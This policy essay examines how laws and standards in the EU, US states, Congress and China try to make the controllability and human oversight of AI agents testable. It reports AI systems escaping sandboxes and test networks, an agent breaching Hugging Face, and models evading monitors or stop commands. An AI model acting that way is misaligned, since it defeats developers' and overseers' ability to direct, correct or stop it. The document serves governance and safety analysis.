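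CEN and CENELEC answered in an annex to the same reply. Their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, but every draft goes through a public enquiry open to all interested parties. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about AI, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. That newsletter, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), describes all ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

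The two sides also disagree about who sits on the committee. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21. This is some evidence against the charge of corporate dominance, but outsiders cannot check it because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The "independent" experts may also include consultants with corporate clients, which is one of the things Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to find out. On the platform, the Commission itself can see only which national body appointed each expert.

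The Commission has a good argument against applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because they would exclude people who work for AI providers, whose knowledge the committee needs. But publishing affiliations would exclude nobody, and the Commission's main answer on that point was that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

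The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their work before citing it. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent. The European Ombudsman's news item two days later was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

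The European Ombudsman's finding clears the Commission's conduct but leaves open the wider question of public access. In April she had pointed out, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court has not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and participant lists. For now, the Commission interprets the law as allowing the public to claim access to a standard only after the Official Journal has cited it.

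### Referring to the state of the art

A law can also refer to a level of technical knowledge without naming any document. German law has three such levels, which the Federal Constitutional Court set out in its 1978 decision on a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar.

- The *generally recognised rules of technology* are what most practitioners accept. An authority or court only has to find out the prevailing view, but the law then lags behind new methods.
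- The *state of the art* is the front line of technical development, whether or not most practitioners have adopted it. Officials have to take a position in engineers' disputes about what is necessary and feasible.
- The *state of science and technology* requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge considers necessary. If nobody can yet build them, the authority must refuse the licence.

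German nuclear law used the strictest grade, and the question in Kalkar was whether such an open phrase gave officials too much discretion. The Court upheld the phrase. It accepted that the legislature must make the fundamental decisions itself, but reasoned that a fixed rule would soon become outdated and protect people less well than a standard tied to current knowledge. It did not demand absolute safety, and held that citizens must accept the risks that remain beyond the limits of practical reason.

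The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which Tamponi and colleagues understand as whatever practice is widely accepted as good at a given time. Despite the name, this is closer to the lowest German grade than to the middle one. The requirement works for testing a welded joint, where practitioners agree. *MARLA* finds no consensus on the threshold for compliance in a given context for bias, robustness or accuracy, so an inspector looking for the acknowledged practice in these areas would often find several competing ones.

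A stricter grade would not require agreement among practitioners. If a law tied human control of AI agents to the state of science and technology, an authority would have to refuse permission whenever researchers considered a precaution necessary but nobody could yet build it. Developers would then bear the burden of scientific uncertainty, much as they would in the top tiers of the Future of Life Institute's proposal. This also demands a lot of officials, who have to follow the research and defend their reading of it in court. Germany could manage that for a small number of reactors, each with its own licensing procedure. It might be feasible for the few companies that train the most capable models, but hardly for every recruitment tool on the European market.

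## Requiring developers to set their own criteria and holding them to those

The EU has requested no technical standards for general-purpose models. It relies on management-based regulation for the most capable ones, and so do California and New York. The law names the risks, and the developer writes a safety framework explaining how it will measure them and at what thresholds it will add safeguards or hold a model back. A regulator can then check whether the framework exists, whether it is adequate and whether the company follows it. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of a consensus forming around this approach.

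### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, including a duty to attack their own models as part of evaluation. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Independent experts led its drafting. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

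The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, which takes a provider through these steps:

1. *Write a framework.* The provider describes its tests, its thresholds and the safeguards it will need at each one. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, within five business days.
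2. *Identify the risks.* The provider searches for systemic risks itself, but it must always consider four. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
3. *Analyse each risk.* The provider gathers outside evidence, evaluates the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a figure or a word such as "moderate".
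4. *Set acceptance criteria.* For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached.
5. *Decide.* The provider compares the results with its criteria, allowing a safety margin, and proceeds only if it finds every risk acceptable, individually and together.
6. *Mitigate.* If a risk is unacceptable, the provider holds back, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the analysis.
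7. *Report.* By the day of release, the AI Office normally receives a Model Report. It justifies the decision, gives the conditions under which the justification would stop holding, and includes test results with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

In a hypothetical test for loss of control, a company measures how often a model can complete a forbidden side task without an automated monitor noticing, and sets a tier at 20% of attempts. The model succeeds in 60 of 500 trials, or 12%, which is below the tier. But the testers may have prompted the model badly, and if better prompting doubled its success rate, it would reach 24%. If the company had set a safety margin of a factor of two, it would have to act at 10% and this model would fail, whereas a factor of 1.5 would put the limit at about 13% and the model would pass.

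The chapter lists factors the margin must account for, including weak testing, capability gains after the test and safeguards being bypassed. It requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. The provider therefore chooses both the tier and the size of the margin.

The chapter is more demanding about testing methods than the rules for high-risk systems are. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. This resembles the middle grade in German law. An AI Office official would not have to show that most companies had abandoned a method before rejecting an evaluation as outdated.

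The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is not law, so the fine would be for breaching the Act, but a signatory that ignored its own framework would have lost its main evidence of compliance.

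### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills shifted toward transparency and away from liability. The result was SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

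These developers must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. Developers must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new model.

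Tam notes in *United States* that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought its text close to California's and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, with some redactions, and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California |
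| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades its developer's or user's control and contributes to a catastrophe | Close to California's wording |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 treats loss of control as one possible cause of a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws include among these incidents a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

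In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Under California's SB 53, a breach like this isn't a loss of control if it injures nobody. It might still qualify as deception, but the law excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. The EU definition of loss of control fits the case better because it concerns whether people can direct the model, regardless of the damage.

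California punishes a company for breaking its own framework, an important step beyond requiring publication. But no state official has to approve the thresholds, so the law requires a company to have a framework and follow it but does little to ensure that the framework is adequate. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue risks up to $300 million under the AI Act, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

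A law that punishes companies for breaking their commitments, without judging what those commitments say, gives companies a reason to write vague ones. If a framework says that staff will pause training within 30 minutes of a serious alert, a prosecutor needs only the time stamps to show that they took 45. If it says only that staff will respond promptly, the prosecutor also has to argue that 45 minutes was not prompt.

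### Three federal proposals

No federal statute imposes such duties yet. The chief executives of the leading American AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they leave to the developer.

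Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves the most to developers, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the version she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, developers would write plans for managing severe risks and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own duties, but Trahan dropped that provision in November.

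The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. Jacobs objects in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that at present "the companies write their own rules".

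Yet her draft also uses criteria that developers write themselves for the hardest problem. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, could require developers to "specify ... and adhere to" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also make them maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Until somebody specifies those levels, this requirement is no more testable than the AI Act's "effectively overseen", but under the draft an agency could make the company write down a number. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

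The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from July, would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems and the Department of Homeland Security to write the rules within 90 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident must occur outside structured testing and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach, disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar incident.

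### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI has one of the longest records of working with thresholds it wrote itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy models that reach High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For models that reach Critical, the same condition applies during development.

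An outsider could verify only part of this. The 2025 version of the framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A tester with full access to the model could prove that it had crossed that threshold, because an exploit either works or fails. Proving that it had not is much harder, since a failed attempt may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly or gave up too soon. But a company needs the negative result to justify going ahead without the extra safeguards.

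The phrase "sufficiently minimized" is harder to test, because it comes with no figure or method. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. An inspector with access to the records could confirm that these people met and decided, but not that the remaining risk was small enough.

The thresholds are vague, but they have affected what OpenAI does. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The company paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major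 frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI acted before it was sure Astra had reached the threshold, which is the purpose of a safety margin. The Hugging Face breach also contributed to the pause.

The same announcement contained a much more testable rule. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring system flags a possible violation. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a stated capability. Anyone with the logs could count how often the company met both limits, but at present only OpenAI has them. The words "aims" and "expected" would also give it some room to defend missed limits in court.

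### Safety cases

A safety case has to connect several claims, for example that a model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if it tried, and that staff could stop it in time, whereas a threshold gives a yes or no on one capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

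OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, it cuts frontier models off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

A safety case lets a critic attack each claim separately. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* recounts. A safety case for that run would presumably have relied on the claim that the network was closed, and the incident would have refuted that claim. Without a written safety case, it would be harder to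 tell which other conclusions had depended on it.

A safety case has no pass mark, however, so someone has to judge whether its argument is convincing. At OpenAI, the company's own reviewers and its board committee do this. The EU's Model Report is close to a safety case with an outside reader, since it must justify the decision to proceed and list the conditions that would invalidate it.

### When a company's own criterion binds it

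A self-written criterion is checkable if the company sets it before seeing the results, someone can measure it, the company discloses any change, and breaking it has consequences. The Code of Practice partly meets all four conditions, but a provider may update its framework at any time, including after a disappointing test. The Code requires a dated changelog with reasons, so the AI Office can compare the date of a change with the dates of the tests. The public may see only a summary. In California, the public sees the changed framework itself, but up to 30 days after the change, when the model may already be in use.

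These conditions don't stop a company from choosing an easy threshold. Suppose a provider defines its only unreached tier for loss of control as a model that can seize a national power grid unaided. That tier is measurable, at least in a simulation, and today's model has not reached it, but it would permit almost anything short of disaster. The Code guards against this by requiring the provider to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, which works only if officials are willing to reject a poor justification.

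Companies can also set different thresholds for the same danger. If one developer acts when a model evades its monitor in 10% of trials and another waits for 40%, the first faces more delay, while the public gets only the protection of the second's looser threshold. Shared tiers would solve this, and some developers want them. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory, capability-based safety rules and plans to develop standards with other laboratories in the meantime. Still, some variety may be useful while nobody knows which tests work. The AI Office receives every signatory's framework, so it can see which companies differ from the others and ask them why, which a single developer could not do.

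The most serious of these problems is that developers can revise their own criteria, which can undo a threshold just when it starts to matter. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross thresholds that largely date from 2023. The 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly.

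But banning developers from revising their frameworks would be a mistake. OpenAI says it is tightening its safeguards, and a framework written in 2023 could hardly have anticipated models that break out of test environments. The Code even requires a provider whose model reaches the top tier to define a higher one. Inspectors should therefore check how a revision changes the existing tiers. Adding a tier above Critical is harmless if the safeguards promised at Critical remain. Raising the threshold for Critical after a model has reached it defeats the purpose of setting it, and a law could forbid this unless the regulator agrees.

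### What regulators don't know

Defenders of the method reply that a regulator would set worse criteria. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports independent verifiers, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and freezing them will not work. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar case for management-based regulation. The developer has the model, the test logs and the engineers. An agency that wrote its own tier for monitor evasion would probably choose a test that became outdated within months.

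This is a good reason to let developers design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them choose how much risk is acceptable. A developer knows better than an official how often a model gets past a monitor, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk of catastrophe other people should accept, and it profits from a higher limit. A regulator could set the acceptable level, or at least a minimum set of tiers, and let the developer use its own methods to show that a model stays below them. The SAFE AI Act's government-set standards would allow something like this.

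Regulators need staff with technical expertise even to check a developer's work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed pre-release check would bind developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allow. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with pay and recruitment that could compete for technical talent. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, which would force the Commission to raise the threshold or spread its reviewers very thinly.

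## Breaking controllability into properties that can be measured

An agency with enough experts would still have to tell them what to measure, because "controllable" has several meanings. Engineers use the word for an exact mathematical property, and standards committees use it for the features that let somebody intervene in a system. Legislators often mean that a person would actually manage to intervene.

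### The mathematical test

Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, has a precise test for controllability. The simplest version applies to systems of the form x′ = Ax + Bu, where x is a list of n numbers that represent the system's state, x′ is their rate of change, and u is the input an operator chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if some input can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. This is true exactly when the matrix [B, AB, ..., A^(n−1)B] has rank n, meaning that n of its columns point in independent directions.

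Suppose one air-conditioning unit serves two rooms and always heats or cools both by the same amount, u. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rooms' temperatures in degrees above the outdoor temperature, with time in hours. If both rooms lose heat at the same rate, x₁′ = −x₁ + u and x₂′ = −x₂ + u. B is (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −1). These columns lie along the same line, so the rank is 1 and the system fails the controllability test. If the rooms start equally warm, the unit can never make one warmer than the other.

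If the second room is badly insulated and loses heat twice as fast, then x₂′ = −2x₂ + u and AB becomes (−1, −2), so the rank is 2 and the system passes. An operator could end with the first room one degree warmer and the second at its original temperature. Starting with both rooms at the outdoor temperature, the operator heats both by four degrees and waits 42 minutes, until the first is two degrees above the outdoor temperature and the second is one degree above it. The operator then cools both by one degree.

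The test gives only a yes or a no. If the second room lost heat just 1% faster than the first, the system would still pass, but the same procedure would require heating both rooms by about 270 degrees.

The law cannot use this test, mainly because the test requires A and B. Engineers can write these down for two rooms, but nobody has comparable equations for an AI agent, whose state includes billions of numbers inside the model, the text it is reading and whatever it has changed in other people's databases. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. If the context changes or nothing limits what the system may do, they argue, nobody can design controls that limit its failures. In 1974 the engineer Ching-Tai Lin showed that a diagram of which variables affect which can often replace the exact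 numbers, but an agent that writes its own programs and calls outside services keeps changing that diagram.

The mathematical test also measures something different from the legal one. An agent that obeys any email it receives is easy to steer into almost any state, which is close to what control theorists mean by controllable. Legislators want only authorised people to steer the system, and they mostly care whether those people can bring it to a few safe states. By that standard, even the two rooms that fail the mathematical test are acceptable, because both return to the outdoor temperature once somebody switches the unit off.

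### The ISO/IEC specification

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a definition closer to the legal question. Their voluntary technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so a monitoring program can qualify. An AI system can be controllable if it is able to show its state to the controller and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

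Suppose a factory uses an AI agent to write to suppliers, order parts and pay invoices. To apply TS 8200, the agent's designers would list its states, such as drafting an order, waiting for approval, paying and paused. Each state should mean something to the business, last long enough to be tested, be visible to qualified people (through logs, for instance) and be reachable through defined operations. The designers would also list the control points, where somebody can act on the agent, such as a pause switch, a spending limit and access to the bank account. The subset of control points needed for one purpose, such as stopping payments, is called a span of control.

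Transferring control is a separate step from using it. When a human buyer takes over from the agent, the buyer engages the control points and the agent releases them, but the buyer has not yet ordered or cancelled anything. Ideally the transfer causes little interruption and stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. It can have side effects, such as a parts shortage if the buyer takes over during an urgent order. Both sides can be uncertain during the transfer. The agent may have sent an email that the log does not show yet, and the buyer may not know which invoices the agent has paid.

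A tester could measure each of these parts. They could put the agent into every listed state and check that the display is right, then use each control point and check the result. Straight after a takeover, they could ask the buyer which invoices the agent has paid and compare the answers with the bank's records. TS 8200 has clauses on testing, levels of controllability and estimating costs, but it is a general framework for automated AI systems of every kind and can hardly set one pass mark for all of them. A law that cited it would still have to specify how many wrong answers the buyer may give.

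Two definitions in TS 8200 would cause problems if written into law. One classes uncertain states as unsafe, which is prudent for a machine with ten known states. But nobody can reliably read the plans of an agent built on a large language model, so a strict inspector might have to call nearly all of its states unsafe.

The other problem is the definition of the "out of control state", in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. The reasons given include a broken connection, a defect and a shortage of resources. The definition does not obviously cover an agent that receives a stop command and could obey it but works around it, although many people worry about this case most. An authority could stretch the definition because the list of reasons is open, but it would be safer for a law to cover the case explicitly.

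### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The EU AI Act is more concerned with the people in charge. Under Article 14(4), a provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies;
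- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Overriding and stopping depend largely on the system's design, and TS 8200's control points and state changes describe them fairly well. Understanding, awareness and interpretation depend on the overseer. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. This seems right, because overseers can't do their job without working controls but may still miss problems even when the controls are perfect.

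Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of these to measure. A recruiter may explain the bias correctly in a questionnaire and then accept the agent's ranking every time. Trials with planted errors would show how often recruiters follow a wrong ranking, but that measures their reliance on the system rather than their awareness of the bias. On a literal reading of the requirement, a provider might comply by displaying a warning.

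One could measure reversibility as the share of outputs that people can undo within a stated time. For example, an employer can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the list, but only until somebody else gets the job. For hiring software, the result would therefore depend on the employer's hiring process as much as on the software.

The Act accordingly obliges the provider to make oversight possible (Article 14) and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). An inspector might find that the provider had met its obligations but the deployer had assigned oversight to someone who had to clear 400 applications in a morning and could not review them properly.

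### Taking over, blocking and recovering in Chinese texts

Article 50 of the Chinese model law requires that people be able to intervene and take over "at any time", which combines abilities that TS 8200 separates. Blocking one payment is an intervention, while running the ordering desk in the agent's place requires a transfer of control. The words "at any time" also require constant availability, but a takeover channel that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Some operations also cannot be taken over halfway, such as a bank transfer, which either goes through or does not. A workable version of the duty would limit how long any uninterruptible operation may last and how often the channel may fail.

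China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents describe a sequence of abilities. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, the guidelines identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The passage on software tools is less strict. In an edited machine translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, it says that new security tools should improve these abilities, but it gives no method or deadline and does not name who must comply.

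That translation uses "non-compliant" for the behaviour to be blocked, which is easier to test than "improper" because it presupposes a rule. If the factory's rule is that payments above a certain sum need approval, a tester can induce the agent to attempt 500 such payments without approval and record how many the monitoring software discovers, how many it blocks and how many the factory recovers. Timing would matter as much as the counts, because software that discovers every violation ten seconds after the money has left can only help with recovery.

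"Loss of control" has a second, much larger meaning in Chinese documents. The Standard traces it to an official safety framework of September 2024, which did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a principle of preventing loss of control. An authority could measure operational loss of control by counting incidents. For the larger scenario, it would have to test for warning signs, such as the ability to break out of a closed test environment, because the aim is to prevent the first incident. Such signs are already appearing. Researchers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had got past a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026.

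The May guidelines also sort agents by sector. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, agents in high-risk fields such as health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves. The authorities plan a national platform that gives agents digital identities so that people can trace what each one did.

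### China's planned mandatory standard

The Standardization Administration of China added the mandatory standard for agents to its official programme on 27 June 2026 and allowed 18 months, which suggests completion around the end of 2027. The Cyberspace Administration of China is in charge, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting with a government electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. The drafters do not appear to have published a consultation draft by early December 2026.

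Most of what is known about the standard's content comes from official announcements. According to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), the standard will cover agent products and services offered to the public. It is meant to turn the government's "red lines" into technical requirements that testers can check, and to serve as a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical evaluation. The article describes how risks have spread from what AI systems output to what they do, and mentions leaked information, permissions that get out of control, misuse of tools and agents that depart from the intended goal.

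This would fill the gap that the chatbot standard leaves on agents' actions, but its official English title, "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", translates *anquan* as security. Attacks are part of the problem. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities linked to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in two weeks of April 2026. Some were access control errors, which can let an unauthorised person control the agent. But an agent can also drift from its goal without an attacker, and a standard written mainly by security specialists might give that too little attention.

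*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft by China Mobile staff, may be a preview of the tests. It proposes 55 metrics in four groups, with methods that include static checks, dynamic checks and simulated attacks. Han, Chen and colleagues submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body that writes internet standards, and it may have no connection with the mandatory standard.

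### Control, oversight and the cases where neither works

Legal texts use "control" and "oversight" almost interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood separate them by timing and level. Control is operational, takes place before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards or at the level of management and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to prevent future ones. For example, a spending limit is control, while an appeal to a human against an automated decision is oversight. A supervisor who watches an agent live and steps in is overseeing it, but needs a control to step in. By these definitions, the AI Act's article on human oversight includes a good deal of control.

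Controls and oversight need different evidence. A tester examines a control by trying to make the failure happen. To examine oversight, the tester lets failures happen and measures how many of them people find, how late they find them and how much of the damage they can repair.

Manheim and Homewood also set out what each method needs in order to work:

- Automatic control needs limits that designers can define completely in advance. Fuel injection in an engine is too fast for any human supervisor, but engineers can specify its limits.
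- Live human supervision needs somebody who understands the system and has time to act before the harm occurs.
- Correction afterwards needs failures that people can detect and damage that they can undo, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

Where none of these conditions holds, no existing method suffices. One of the paper's examples comes close to this case. When a language model changes the code of a complicated program, automatic tests can catch some mistakes, but watching the changes live is of little use because even the program's developers often don't understand what the changes will do. The paper concludes that neither control nor oversight is enough for many proposed autonomous systems, and that these may not even be viable ways to reduce the risk.

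Article 14 seems to be based on the assumption that good design can make effective oversight possible for any high-risk system. A testable requirement could instead oblige the provider to show which condition for effective oversight its system meets, and block the system if it meets none.

However, some of the conditions are partly a matter of choice. A company can give a supervisor time to act by making its agent wait ten minutes before each deletion, and a way to undo mistakes by keeping a backup for 30 days. Companies buy agents for their speed, so they will not like the delay. But if they accept such drawbacks, supervision may be possible in many cases where it seems impossible. A delay would not help with an agent that hides what it is doing, because the supervisor would not notice anything to stop.

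For situations with no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose people at the factory review half of the agent's orders, notice 40% of the errors in them and correct 90% of those they notice. They then correct 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 18% of all errors. Reviewing every order would raise this only to 36%, so the factory should probably work on detection first. The calculation assumes that errors are as common in the reviewed orders as in the rest. A factory that reviews the riskiest half would do better than 18%.

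The two researchers also propose a standard form for documenting each method of supervision. It has entries for the risks covered, the human involvement, when the method is feasible, how it can fail and the plan for reviewing it. The form has no entry for a pass mark, but an authority could easily add one.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where Article 36, a British campaign group, promoted it from 2013. The group argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer signals a target, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the attack.

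In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven broke "meaningful human control" into two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anybody to approve each action, so in principle a very fast system could meet both.

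To test tracking, testers could give the ordering agent the same task twice, adding the second time that one supplier is under investigation for forced labour, and see whether its orders change. To test tracing, they could ask the responsible manager to predict what the agent will do in 20 unfamiliar situations. These trials would catch bad failures, but they would not show whether control is meaningful, because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and a manager may predict the agent's behaviour accurately without taking responsibility for it.

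The tradition is still useful as a warning about compliance in form only. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person only approves what a computer has already determined, and cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's concern that human involvement could become an "empty procedural shell".

### Model, system or deployment

The texts also differ on what should be controllable. The EU Code of Practice defines loss of control in terms of a model, and Xinhua mentions Chinese ethics review guidelines that require models to remain controllable. TS 8200 and Article 14 apply to systems.

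A stop button is part of the system built around a model, but some relevant properties belong to the model itself, such as how often it obeys an instruction to stop or how well it can evade a monitor. A developer can test these once for thousands of customers, most of whom could do little about a bad result. The results may not hold for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and train the safeguards away.

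The result of testing a complete system depends on where one draws its boundary. TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as a "system of systems", with one part providing the AI and the other the control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human inspectors. One can call the inspectors overseers of a separate machine, or call the line and the inspectors a single system with humans in the loop. The inspectors catch the same number of defects either way. But if a law lets the provider draw the boundary, the provider can leave out the weakest part, which will often be a tired inspector.

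How a system is deployed can change how controllable it is, even when the model and software stay the same. A self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain loses that safeguard when it carries only children. One buyer may be able to supervise an agent that places 20 orders a day, but not one that places 20,000.

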